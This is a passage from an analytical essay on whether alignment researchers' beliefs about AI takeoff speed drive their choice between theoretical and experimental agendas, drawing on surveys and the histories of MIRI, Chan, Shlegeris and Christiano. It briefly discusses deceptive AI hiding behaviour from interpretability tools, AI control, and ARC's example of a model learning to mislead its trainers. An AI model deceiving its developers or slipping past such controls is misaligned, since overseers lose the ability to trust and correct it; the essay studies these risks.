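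The interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Some said that strong believers leave universities to join AI companies. Another thought that working at a company strengthens the belief, because employees see rapid progress first-hand. Part of the difference may also lie in what people are willing to say, since academics may keep quiet about an explosion for fear of looking like cranks, while companies have investors to impress.

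The gap could also be partly chance. As an invented example, suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If employer made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in seven.

### Risk estimates, timelines and employers

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, its organisers asked attendees about AI risk, timelines and how to spend the community's resources, and published the answers of the 59 people who consented. The median respondent put the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the chance of AGI arriving by 2033 at 50%.

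People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. The correlation was *r* = −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. To estimate how much chance could have affected this figure, we can convert it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* people. Here *z* is −0.255 with a standard error of 0.134, which gives a 95% interval of −0.517 to 0.007 for *z*, or about −0.48 to 0.01 for *r*. The data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship and, just barely, with none.

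Even a precise figure would link risk to timelines, not to takeoff speed. The timelines also depended on beliefs about robots, because the organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. One respondent said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer.

Among the same respondents, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards the community putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and the rest leaned towards it putting in fewer. This is some evidence that beliefs about the future affect priorities. But both theorists and experimenters work on misaligned AI, so it doesn't show which of the two agendas they prefer.

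Researchers may also work on something other than what they think the community should prioritize. Respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% named technical safety research. A technical researcher might leave out her own field because she thinks it already has more money than it can use.

In an older survey, which a MIRI employee ran in May 2021, respondents could say whether they did technical or strategic work and name their employer. The employee sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the future would lose most of its potential value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would do so because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

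The second question comes close to asking about alignment difficulty, so in principle we could compare those beliefs across employers. But only 27 people named an employer, and five of those worked at MIRI. The wording of the question about too little research was also a problem. One person answered 15%, but said the figure would be about the same as their other answer, 30%, if "research" included work done while building AGI. If interpretation can change an answer that much, it could easily hide a real difference between two employers.

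Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a much broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The answers fell into two clusters, one reflecting a view of AI as a tool that people control and the other a view of AI as an agent that people may not be able to control.

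People who knew the safety literature were more often in the second cluster. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading about alignment may have made people more worried, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

Field didn't ask about takeoff speed or agendas. Even if he had, the results would have shown little about alignment researchers, because only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, were safety researchers. Every average he gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh (1.86, 4.29, 3.57 and so on), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

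### Preferences for theory or experiments

The best source for researchers' opinions about the agendas themselves is AE Studio's 2024 *Survey for alignment researchers*. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, invited anyone associated with alignment to fill in an online form and promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each researcher who did. About 125 people took part.

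Respondents to the survey in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found tests of existing models and interpretability most promising, followed by other experimental methods such as retraining models to remove deception, then getting AI to solve alignment, and lastly theory. A representative of MATS, a training programme, commented that its applicants and mentors had similar priorities, which is useful support because applicants are choosing work for themselves.

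The published results include no question about takeoff speed, but respondents did say whether they expected AGI within five years and whether they expected superintelligence in that time. AE Studio released the anonymised data, so anyone could check whether people who expected AGI but not superintelligence rated theory differently. However, most respondents didn't expect even AGI that soon, so their answers don't show how long a gap they expected between AGI and superintelligence.

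Temperament is a rival explanation that AE Studio could test. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, predicted people's views on alignment from their personality and moral values better than chance. How highly people valued liberty best predicted whether they supported a pause in AI development, and their self-control best predicted how promising they found work on controlling AI. If temperament also influences takeoff beliefs, it could be a confounder. But predictions that beat chance can still be wrong very often, and AE Studio didn't relate temperament to the work people actually did.

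AE Studio also measured how steeply people discount the future, by asking them to choose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. Those who discounted more steeply were slightly more supportive of theory (*r* = 0.19, *p* = 0.03). AE Studio suggests that these people feel less urgency about alignment and so are more patient with work that has no immediate use. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because theory takes a long time to produce results and should appeal to people who don't mind waiting.

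If discounting and support for theory were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 3% of samples (*p* = 0.03). Such a result is weaker evidence when researchers examine many pairs of variables. AE Studio measured at least 12 traits and sorted research directions into four groups, which makes at least 48 possible pairs. Even if none were truly related, we would expect one or two to reach *p* = 0.03 (48 × 0.03 = 1.4). AE Studio called its survey exploratory and asked others to replicate the main results. Even if the measured correlation is accurate, discounting would account for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory (0.19²).

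More recent opinions come from polls by CaML, a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) opened the first set to forum readers in June, and *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) opened another in July. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* covers 15 statements, on which readers cast 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement. A panel of 14 researchers had already rated 14 of the statements privately.

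One statement, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, bears on how difficult alignment is and whether a major experimental agenda can succeed. Among forum readers, 84% agreed with it. The 14-person panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The 95% interval is about −1.1 to +1.9, so the panel as a whole might lean towards agreement or disagreement.

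CaML doesn't break the results down by agenda or report any results on takeoff speed. The panel also wouldn't be a good sample for studying how the two are related, since one reader counted about five members who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience. Another reader told CaML that his answers to some statements could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. A question about "slow takeoff" would have the same problem.

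### Who answers

Each survey measures a different link, in a different group of people.

| Survey | People who answered | Link it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Time in the field and belief in one fast scenario |
| MIRI employee, 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Employer or type of work and risk estimates |
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125, by open invitation | Temperament and opinions of research directions |
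| Field, 2025 | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | Job or knowledge of alignment and beliefs about risk |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | 25 of 182 (14%) | Employer and views on an intelligence explosion |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Timelines and risk or spending priorities |
| CaML, 2026 | 14 panel members and about 96 voters per statement | None between beliefs and work |

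A low response rate matters most if the people who don't reply differ from those who do. AE Studio's list of organisations with at least one respondent includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but neither MIRI nor Google DeepMind. Some respondents didn't name their employer, so staff from either might have taken part. If nobody from MIRI did, the sample lacked people from the organisation best known for agent foundations, and theory might have ranked higher had they responded.

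One person who quit the survey halfway through suspected that it would mostly attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents were funded for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This is good evidence that most respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical of the field.

Even if every alignment researcher answers a survey, differences in who joins the field can create a correlation between takeoff beliefs and research agendas. Suppose 400 graduates are considering alignment. Half expect a fast takeoff and half a slow one, and each half has 100 people suited to theory and 100 suited to experiments. Among those who expect a fast takeoff, 40% in both groups are worried enough to join. Among those who expect a slow one, 40% of the experimenters join because AI companies offer them good jobs,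 but only 10% of the theorists do. As a result, 40 of the 50 theorists in the field expect a fast takeoff, compared with 40 of the 80 experimenters.

The field then contains 80 people who expect a fast takeoff, half of whom do theory, and 50 who expect a slow one, a fifth of whom do theory. A perfect survey of the field would find a gap of 30 percentage points in the share doing theory, even though takeoff beliefs affected only who joined and everyone chose between theory and experiments by what suited them. To detect this, we would need to survey people who considered alignment and went elsewhere.

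Respondents may also misreport their beliefs. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalls feeling uneasy about giving genuine probabilities in an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, apparently the one by Clarke and colleagues. The commenter had also noticed giving unusually low probabilities of imminent transformative AI to people who might find high ones off-putting. If researchers adjust their stated takeoff views to suit their colleagues, a survey would exaggerate how much people in the same office agree.

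### A study that could decide the matter

A better study would need more people. Suppose the true correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and doing theory is 0.2, which corresponds to a Fisher's *z* of 0.203. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.203)² + 3 people, or just under 200. With 59 people, the chance would be only about one in three.

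A survey needs more respondents when its questions are vague, because the answers are less reliable. If the true correlation is 0.3 and everyone's answers are perfectly reliable, about 85 people are enough to detect it. If only 70% of the variation in answers to each question reflects what the question is meant to measure, the expected correlation falls to 0.21 and the survey needs about 176 people.

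Testing rival explanations requires an even larger sample. If training, employer and funding together predict half of the variation in takeoff beliefs, only the other half can help us separate the effect of those beliefs from the effects of these three factors. That roughly doubles the required sample, to about 400 people. At the 2020 response rate of 56%, the organisers would have to invite just over 700 researchers. At Field's 10%, they would need to invite 4,000, which may be more than the number of people who work on alignment.

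Survey organisers should pay respondents and keep the invitation neutral. The organisers of one survey of machine-learning researchers offered many participants $50 and didn't mention AGI, risk or timelines beforehand, to draw fewer replies from people worried about AI. The response rate was still only 17%. In a survey of alignment researchers, organisers could use the researchers' publications to check whether theorists and experimenters had replied at similar rates.

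The questionnaire should cover all the explanations at once:

- **Takeoff:** the probability that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than a month, less than a year and less than five years, and how much warning weaker systems will give.
- **Difficulty:** the chance that alignment succeeds if takeoff lasts three weeks, and if it lasts three years.
- **Agenda:** the share of the past year's working time spent on theory and on experiments, checked against publications by someone who hasn't seen the other answers.
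- **Training:** degrees and skills before entering the field, and whether the person acquired any of them in order to work on alignment.
- **Funding and access:** who pays for the work, which models the person can use, and which other jobs or grants they could have taken.

Asking researchers for probabilities is better than asking them to choose between "fast" and "slow", because a researcher may prepare for a fast takeoff that she thinks is unlikely. Analysts should also report results with and without adjusting for perceived alignment difficulty, since beliefs about takeoff speed may affect the choice of agenda by changing how difficult researchers think alignment is.

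A single survey would still not show whether forecasts influence researchers' choice of agenda or the reverse, so the organisers should repeat it every year. If 400 people answer the first survey and 80% of each year's respondents return the next year, 320, 256 and 205 people would answer the three follow-ups. If a tenth of the respondents to each follow-up had changed agendas since the year before, the study would record about 78 changes. Analysts could then see whether people tend to revise their forecasts before or after they change agendas.

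However, a new job could change both a researcher's takeoff belief and their agenda within the same year. Survey organisers cannot assign takeoff beliefs at random, but they can randomly assign scenarios. Half the respondents would suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2030 and becomes superintelligent in three weeks, and the other half that this takes three years. All respondents would say how they would divide the coming year between theory and experiments if either came with the same salary and full access to frontier models. Both scenarios use the same arrival date so that differences in timelines do not affect the comparison. A user of an alignment forum once asked researchers a similar question about takeoffs twice as fast or twice as slow as they expected, but did not assign the versions at random.

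Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four articles, three of them warnings about AI or other technology and one an ordinary news story, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. Asking respondents to suppose that a scenario is true may work better than giving them an article, because they don't have to be persuaded.

If the share of time people would give to theory has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a survey with 200 people in each group could detect a difference of about 8 points between groups. The organisers could also tell half of each group that alignment has turned out to be moderately hard. If takeoff speed changed plans only among people who weren't told this, the reason would probably be that it changes how hard they expect alignment to be. This comparison is much less sensitive, because with 100 people per version it could detect only a difference of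 about 17 points between the effect of takeoff speed on people who were told and its effect on those who weren't.

People don't always know what they would do, and an engineer who says she would move to theory may find a reason to stay. The yearly answers would provide a check on these predictions. If respondents who later come to expect a much faster or slower takeoff change their work as they predicted, the scenario answers are probably a good guide to what the rest of the field would do.

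## Whether agendas changed when takeoff beliefs changed

If takeoff beliefs guide the choice of agenda, some researchers who change their minds about takeoff should also change their work. Following the same person or group over time tests this better than comparing a theorist with an engineer, because training and temperament mostly stay fixed.

A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose the share of her time that a researcher gives to theory is:

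*a* + *b* × *p* + *c*

Here *a* stands for her fixed traits, *p* is the probability she gives to a fast takeoff, and *c* covers everything else that can change, such as her employer or the models she can use. If we subtract her share in one year from her share in a later year, *a* drops out:

change in share = *b* × (change in *p*) + (change in *c*)

If *p* falls by 50 percentage points and her theory share falls by 20 while *c* stays the same, then *b* is 0.4 (20 ÷ 50), whether she is a mathematician or an engineer.

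In practice, when a researcher's beliefs about takeoff change, other influences on her choice of agenda rarely stay the same. In the same year, she might also change jobs, see a project fail and start to expect AGI sooner. Dates help, since a change in belief that came after a change in agenda can't have caused it. Reasons written down at the time also help, because people may later remember a tidier story.

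If a researcher's beliefs about takeoff speed change but their agenda doesn't, this is weaker evidence against a link between the two than it seems, because the new beliefs may still favor the same agenda. In the earlier invented example, theory was the better choice for anyone who put the chance of a fast takeoff above 10%, so a researcher whose estimate fell from 80% to 15% should have kept working on theory.

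### MIRI's three turns

MIRI has one of the longest public records of any alignment group. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI says it focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013, then ran an engineering-heavy research programme from 2017 to 2020, and turned to policy and communication in 2023. So the research its leaders gave up on in 2020 was mainly the engineering-heavy programme. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

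MIRI's leaders' view of takeoff seems to have changed much less. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's 2018 case for slow takeoff, a MIRI staff member called MIRI's people the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff. They also warned readers not to take the lack of a full reply as a sign that MIRI now agreed with Christiano.

The same discussion quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as saying that "discontinuity" was usually a misreading of his position. He expected people to try many designs, and some new system to improve along a much steeper curve than existing ones. He thought that system might surpass all human knowledge within an afternoon of coming online. Yudkowsky was still arguing against Christiano in 2021 that takeoff would be fast, and MIRI's 2025 introduction to the problem again forecast a quick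 transition to superintelligence.

The 2017 turn followed a change in timelines. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reports that senior staff had come to think AGI would probably arrive sooner than they used to expect. One reason was that AlphaGo needed fewer new ideas to beat the best Go players than they had thought. They noted that Go programs had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest within months. MIRI used this as evidence about how many breakthroughs AGI still required, though it sounds like evidence for a fast takeoff.

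According to MIRI, shorter timelines affected its research by changing which projects could produce results in time and by making it more likely that AGI would resemble existing machine learning. MIRI began hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas. It said it had already been moving in this direction for other reasons, so the new timelines sped up the change.

The group moved towards engineering while still expecting a fast takeoff, which doesn't fit the common account well. It didn't move to prosaic alignment, though. Soares later wrote that he was most excited by a search for practical foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks.

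By the end of 2020 he thought that project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he explains that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. They were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how hard alignment seemed. He didn't know whether they had carried out the work badly, chosen an inherently difficult area or started from a flawed theory. He didn't cite a change in his view of takeoff speed as a reason.

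MIRI didn't turn to mainstream experiments after the failure. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next projects to differ from the popular ones. MIRI said some staff left for other work because it was moving away from research that particularly suited them. Staff members' skills therefore affected who stayed, though they hadn't determined MIRI's decision.

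MIRI gave two main reasons for turning to policy. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope for public outreach after policymakers and the public took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than they expected, and those staff now found it more plausible that developers could build dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

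MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both main reasons. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said it still supported some alignment research.

In the discussion under the January update, a MIRI staff member said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they didn't assume that nobody will solve alignment in time. This suggests that, at least for this person, support for MIRI's new agenda depended on pessimism about alignment research.

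Lisa Thiergart of MIRI drew a different conclusion. She wrote in a footnote to MIRI's update that it had a greater comparative advantage in research over the medium to long term, and that it should hire more empirical researchers. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. If the reader is right, MIRI's loss of hope may have been premature, but it could still have caused the change in its agenda.

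### What a steady belief in fast takeoff could still do

A belief that stays the same can't explain a change of agenda by itself, but it can affect how people respond to other news. MIRI's leaders might have tolerated slow progress if they had expected a long takeoff with time to finish the research.

A rough calculation suggests that timelines mattered more. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median forecast was nine years away. If someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived, and an even chance of arriving within nine years, then the chance that it takes more than *t* years is 2^(−*t*/9).

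| Invented example: a research programme that needs 20 more years | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| Even chance of AGI within 9 years, takeoff of weeks | 21% |
| Even chance of AGI within 9 years, takeoff of 3 years | 27% |
| Even chance of AGI within 20 years, takeoff of weeks | 50% |

A takeoff that lasts three years longer gives alignment researchers only three more years to work. The extra time would help more if aligned AIs could do the research themselves during takeoff, as in Greenblatt's handover calculation. MIRI doubts that such AIs would be trustworthy, so takeoff speed matters less to its plans.

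The published case for agent foundations doesn't depend directly on takeoff speed either. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected four arguments for the agenda from papers, forum discussions and conversations with experts:

- **Incidental utility:** the work teaches people something useful, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail.
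- **Deconfusion:** people can't align a powerful AI while they are still confused about what agents are, much as engineers couldn't reach the Moon without calculus.
- **Precise specification:** an exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one AI that they understand well enough to align.
- **Prediction:** an exact theory would let people predict roughly how any AI will act, including one that others built by methods nobody understands.

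Prediction is much more ambitious than precise specification because the theory has to cover every advanced AI instead of one chosen design. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute that aim to MIRI. John Wentworth, who doubted that slow takeoff would expose hidden failures, said he was working towards prediction.

Rice and Manheim also give three conditions for agent foundations to be a promising agenda: AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning looks unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the last three arguments holds. Beliefs about takeoff speed can affect whether a researcher accepts the second condition. Someone who comes to expect a slow takeoff may decide that experimenters will have time to succeed and stop prioritizing agent foundations, but someone who thinks experiments would fail anyway has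 no such reason to switch.

### Lawrence Chan's move towards experiments

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, changed both his takeoff view and his preferred methods in the direction the common account predicts. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, he compares his opinions when he began his PhD in autumn 2018 with his opinions in around early 2024.

In 2018 he mostly agreed with MIRI about takeoff. He would have given less than a 30% chance to a four-year doubling of the economy, which Christiano had proposed as the sign of a slow takeoff. By 2024 he expected AI development to be somewhat incremental, though not especially smooth, and expected early systems to provide much more value before AI transformed the world. He had also changed his forecast for human-level AI, from a median of 2050–60 to probably by 2035.

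Over the same period he lost faith in much theoretical work. He had thought that academic machine-learning theory had a decent chance of helping alignment, but its bounds turned out to be mostly vacuous, guaranteeing, for example, only that a model will be wrong no more than 100% of the time. He had also worked on inferring human values from behaviour, and now considered most of that work useless. He had become much keener on quick experiments, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

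He attributed this mainly to results. Experiments had taught him far more than pure theory, and obvious techniques had worked better than he expected. He also no longer thought theory was likely to help in time, which is a reason about timelines rather than takeoff speed. He connected takeoff speed most directly to a different priority, the danger of people misusing AI. A slower takeoff gives people more time to misuse it.

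Several of Chan's new opinions may have come from a single change in outlook. In 2018 he thought AGI required many key insights about intelligence, so he expected it to arrive later and take off faster. In 2019, because of GPT-2, an early language model, he came to think that simply training larger models on more data could keep improving them. That view would make AGI seem closer, progress more gradual, and experiments on existing models more relevant to AGI. In the model above, this means *c* and *p* change at the same time. Comparing Chan's views over time controls for his mathematical ability but not for this shared cause.

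His view of his own abilities changed too. He had expected to contribute by proving theorems and solving technical problems, but found that most of his recent value came from technical writing and helping finish projects. He also left out some opinions about AI companies because he didn't want to annoy METR, a group that tests AI models, by sharing them without checking with its communications staff. Even a frank account can therefore omit reasons that involve an employer.

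One commenter on *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* said that Chan's changes in view closely matched those of the average person working on AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area over the previous five to ten years. Chan agreed that this was at least roughly right. If people there mostly influenced each other, ten histories like his would provide little more evidence than one.

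### Shlegeris and the delay between belief and work

Buck Shlegeris also went from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a slow one. His work changed around the same time, but the reasons for that change are hard to separate. He was at MIRI in 2020 and had moved to Redwood Research by 2022, when he published his argument about what takeoff speed means for safety work. Redwood has since worked largely on AI control experiments.

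AI control suits someone who expects a slow takeoff, since it is most useful while AIs are capable enough to be dangerous but still weak enough for people to restrain. But he joined Redwood before he wrote that he had only just appreciated how much takeoff speed should affect his work. That realisation therefore can't have caused the move, although his general belief in slow takeoff may have contributed to it.

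The delay would also distort a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose a researcher becomes convinced of slow takeoff in 2019, works out in 2022 what this means for her projects, and changes them in 2023. A study that measured her beliefs and work in 2018 and 2020 would find a large change in her beliefs but none in her work, while a study that started in 2021 would find a change in her work but none in her beliefs.

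Shlegeris later commented that the point was crucial and still explained many disagreements about AI safety. Another comment under his post says that safety researchers often do much worse work because they don't think enough about takeoff speed. If that is right, many researchers have never applied their takeoff beliefs to their choice of project, and changing those beliefs would not change their agendas.

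### When results or arguments change the agenda

Research results can change an agenda without any change in takeoff belief. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering neural networks and more into safety problems on which it could measure progress. The team had been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Simpler methods had worked better for detecting harmful requests.

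The same company's 2025 safety plan assumed approximate continuity, so the team changed direction without any visible change in the company's takeoff assumption. Both the old and new directions were empirical, so a survey that sorted people only into theorists and experimenters would have missed the change.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, changed his mind about a strategy after rethinking what capable AI would be like. He had believed that language models merely simulate the text of different speakers, and that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, is what makes a model dangerous. On that view, developers could safely turn language models into superhuman helpers with light retraining. He taught this to people learning about alignment.

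He now thinks that an AI able to do useful superhuman research must choose actions because of the outcomes it expects, since otherwise it couldn't get around unfamiliar obstacles. Such an AI has goals of some kind, and developers may fail to specify them correctly, no matter how little reinforcement learning they used. Current language models are useful and fairly safe because they mostly lack this ability. He says he wrongly assumed that they would still lack it once they could do research. He blames ideas that were popular at the time and his own attempt to learn too much from whichever technology was performing best.

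This is a change of belief about alignment difficulty, and takeoff speed plays only a small part in it. Gillen described the risk of an AI escaping and rapidly improving itself as secondary. He said he might reconsider if models stayed at exactly the level of human researchers for more than 24 months, because people might then learn how to get good safety research out of them. But he expected developers to respond to mediocre research by making the models smarter.

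A critic replied that quantity could make up for quality, citing an estimate that the developer of a 2030 model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Gillen expected work of that quality to resemble what every graduate of a training programme would produce in a year if told to "solve alignment properly". They disagree partly about whether many ordinary researchers can solve a problem that may need a few exceptional ideas, and a longer takeoff wouldn't settle that.

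### 2026 as a test for the whole field

In 2026, AI companies reported that their models were doing a fast-growing share of the companies' research. These reports bear on takeoff speed because most accounts of fast takeoff depend on AI improving AI. If many researchers came to think a fast takeoff was more likely that year, the whole field could be used to test whether agendas follow beliefs.

But the reports support more than one forecast. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all research tasks instantly, while people do the rest one after another at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 25% automation the speed-up is only 1.3 times, at 80% it is 5 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. A researcher who accepts the reports can still forecast a gradual takeoff if they expect people to remain necessary for the last fifth of the work, but should forecast a fast one if they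 expect AI to take over that fifth within months.

The models that sped up research also made new alignment experiments possible. Safety researchers can now observe an AI on real research tasks and test whether it is honest when it helps train its successor. This gives people a reason to move towards experiments whatever they believe about takeoff. The reports also suggest that AGI may come sooner, which favours projects that produce results quickly. Counting how many people moved to experiments in 2026 would therefore reveal little about the effect of takeoff beliefs.

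It would be more useful to compare people whose takeoff beliefs changed with people whose beliefs didn't. In the invented example below, both groups got the same new models and changed their timelines by the same amount.

| Invented example | Change in probability of fast takeoff | Time on experiments before | Time on experiments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 researchers who changed their minds | +30 points | 60% | 70% |
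| 40 researchers who didn't | 0 | 60% | 80% |

Both groups moved towards experiments, but those who came to expect a faster takeoff moved 10 points less. If the new models would otherwise have affected both groups equally, the change in belief pushed that group towards theory, as the common account predicts, and *b* is about 0.33 (10 ÷ 30).

That assumption could easily fail, because the people who use the new models most may also be the most likely to expect a fast takeoff and to have good ideas for experiments. The researchers' own explanations could then help. A researcher who drops a project because a takeoff of a few months would leave no time to use its results is acting on a belief about takeoff speed, while one who starts a project because the model it requires now exists is responding to new tools, even if both changes happen in the same month. The companies' reports of automation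 don't show which reason was more common.

### The recorded changes

The histories of MIRI, Chan, Shlegeris, the DeepMind team and Gillen all involve a change in work or advice. People rarely announce that they have changed their minds about takeoff but not their plans, so such cases are probably missing. These histories are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how often a new takeoff belief changes an agenda.

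| Case | Did takeoff belief change? | Did the agenda change? | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | No sign of it | Yes, towards an engineering-heavy programme | Shorter timelines, which sped up an existing trend |
| MIRI, 2020 | No sign of it | Yes, its leaders stopped focusing on that programme | Progress too slow for the time available and the difficulty |
| MIRI, 2023–24 | No sign of it | Yes, to policy and communication | Less hope in research, more in governments and the public |
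| Lawrence Chan, 2018 to about 2024 | Yes, from fast to slower | Yes, from theory towards quick experiments | Experiments had taught him more than theory |
| Buck Shlegeris, by 2022 | Yes, from fast to slow | Yes, but the order of events is unclear | Slow takeoff changes which problems others will solve |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | No sign of it | Yes, within empirical work | Disappointing results from earlier methods |
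| Jeremy Gillen, undated | No sign of it | His recommended strategy did | AI capable of superhuman research would have goals |

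## Researchers whose agenda and takeoff view do not match

Under the common account of the field, a theorist who expects gradual progress is a mismatch, as is an experimenter who expects a sudden jump. People change their forecasts and their projects, so a mismatch counts only if the researcher held the view and did the work at about the same time.

### Paul Christiano's worst-case theory

The best-known example is Paul Christiano, who defends gradual takeoff but founded a group that does theoretical research. In his 2018 essay on takeoff, he predicted that "incredibly powerful AI will emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate the essay passage by passage, and Christiano was still defending the gradual view in September 2021.

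By then Christiano had moved from experiments to theory. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, says he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that aligned language models. He left in January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), at first with no other staff. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions that ARC had a reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract". Christiano therefore held much the same takeoff view when he led experimental work and when he gave it up, so that view can't explain the change by itself.

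Christiano gave his reasons in *My research methodology* in 2021. He argued that most ways of preventing an AI from deceiving its developers depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as the networks grow. He wanted a method that works "regardless of how the empirical facts shake out", so he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with a deceptive AI.

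ARC's best-known example is an AI that guards a diamond. Researchers train it to answer questions about the room on cases where people know whether the diamond is there. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Both strategies get every training question right, but they give different answers if a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Because an AI could plausibly learn to predict people's answers, ARC rejects this training method without testing it.

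In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in *ARC is hiring* that it thinks of many possible algorithms, and that for any one of them "we can virtually always rule it out without doing any experiments". If a refutation on paper takes a day and an experiment takes a month, a theorist can discard about 20 ideas while an experimenter tests one. Quick feedback is therefore a reason for ARC to do theory, although the common account treats it as a reason to run experiments. This reason applies at any takeoff speed. ARC accepts that its approach may completely miss methods that work because of some structure in real models.

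ARC also said it would branch out if it became more pessimistic about solving its theoretical problems or grew large enough to take on other work. It did not mention takeoff in either condition. ARC put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, but it thought most MIRI researchers considered one out of reach without a philosophical breakthrough.

Christiano's view of takeoff may still have influenced which theory he works on. He wants algorithms that are competitive, meaning that developers who use them don't fall behind those who don't. Competitiveness matters more if many companies are building similar systems, as he expects in a gradual takeoff, than if one small group is about to leap ahead of everyone else. This connection is only plausible, though, because he doesn't present the requirement as a consequence of his takeoff view.

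Christiano's training and timelines also suit theory. His PhD in learning theory is good preparation for ARC's work, though he has also run a language-model team. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, from 2023, gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which leaves a 60% chance that theorists have until after 2040. At the time he was working on a new kind of proof that would explain a model's behaviour. He was also leading a push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which tie safety measures to their models' capabilities, so a survey that allowed him only one agenda would have missed part of his work.

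The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has continued to do theory. It later described its focus as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, which uses proofs to check that a system behaves as intended. Its home page still described its research as theoretical when Longterm Wiki saved a copy in February 2026. This shows that ARC's agenda is stable, but it is weaker evidence about its founder's own preferences.

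### How slow Christiano's slow takeoff is

Part of the mismatch comes from the word "slow". In 2022 Christiano wrote that AI would more likely take years than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it would take only months. He thought this speed made alignment harder.

His economic definition allows for such a fast ending. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then two, then one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is a slow takeoff by his definition, because a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling starts. But the six doublings after the one-year doubling take less than a year altogether (6 months + 3 months + 6 weeks and so on), and output grows 64-fold. A researcher who expected this could want the theory finished before those six doublings for the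 same reason as someone who expects a fast takeoff.

The word "gradual" can mislead in the same way. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions come before powerful ones. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it could. Someone who expects a weaker AI to precede a dangerous one by an hour could truthfully say in a survey that they expect precursors.

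### The case for theory in a slow takeoff

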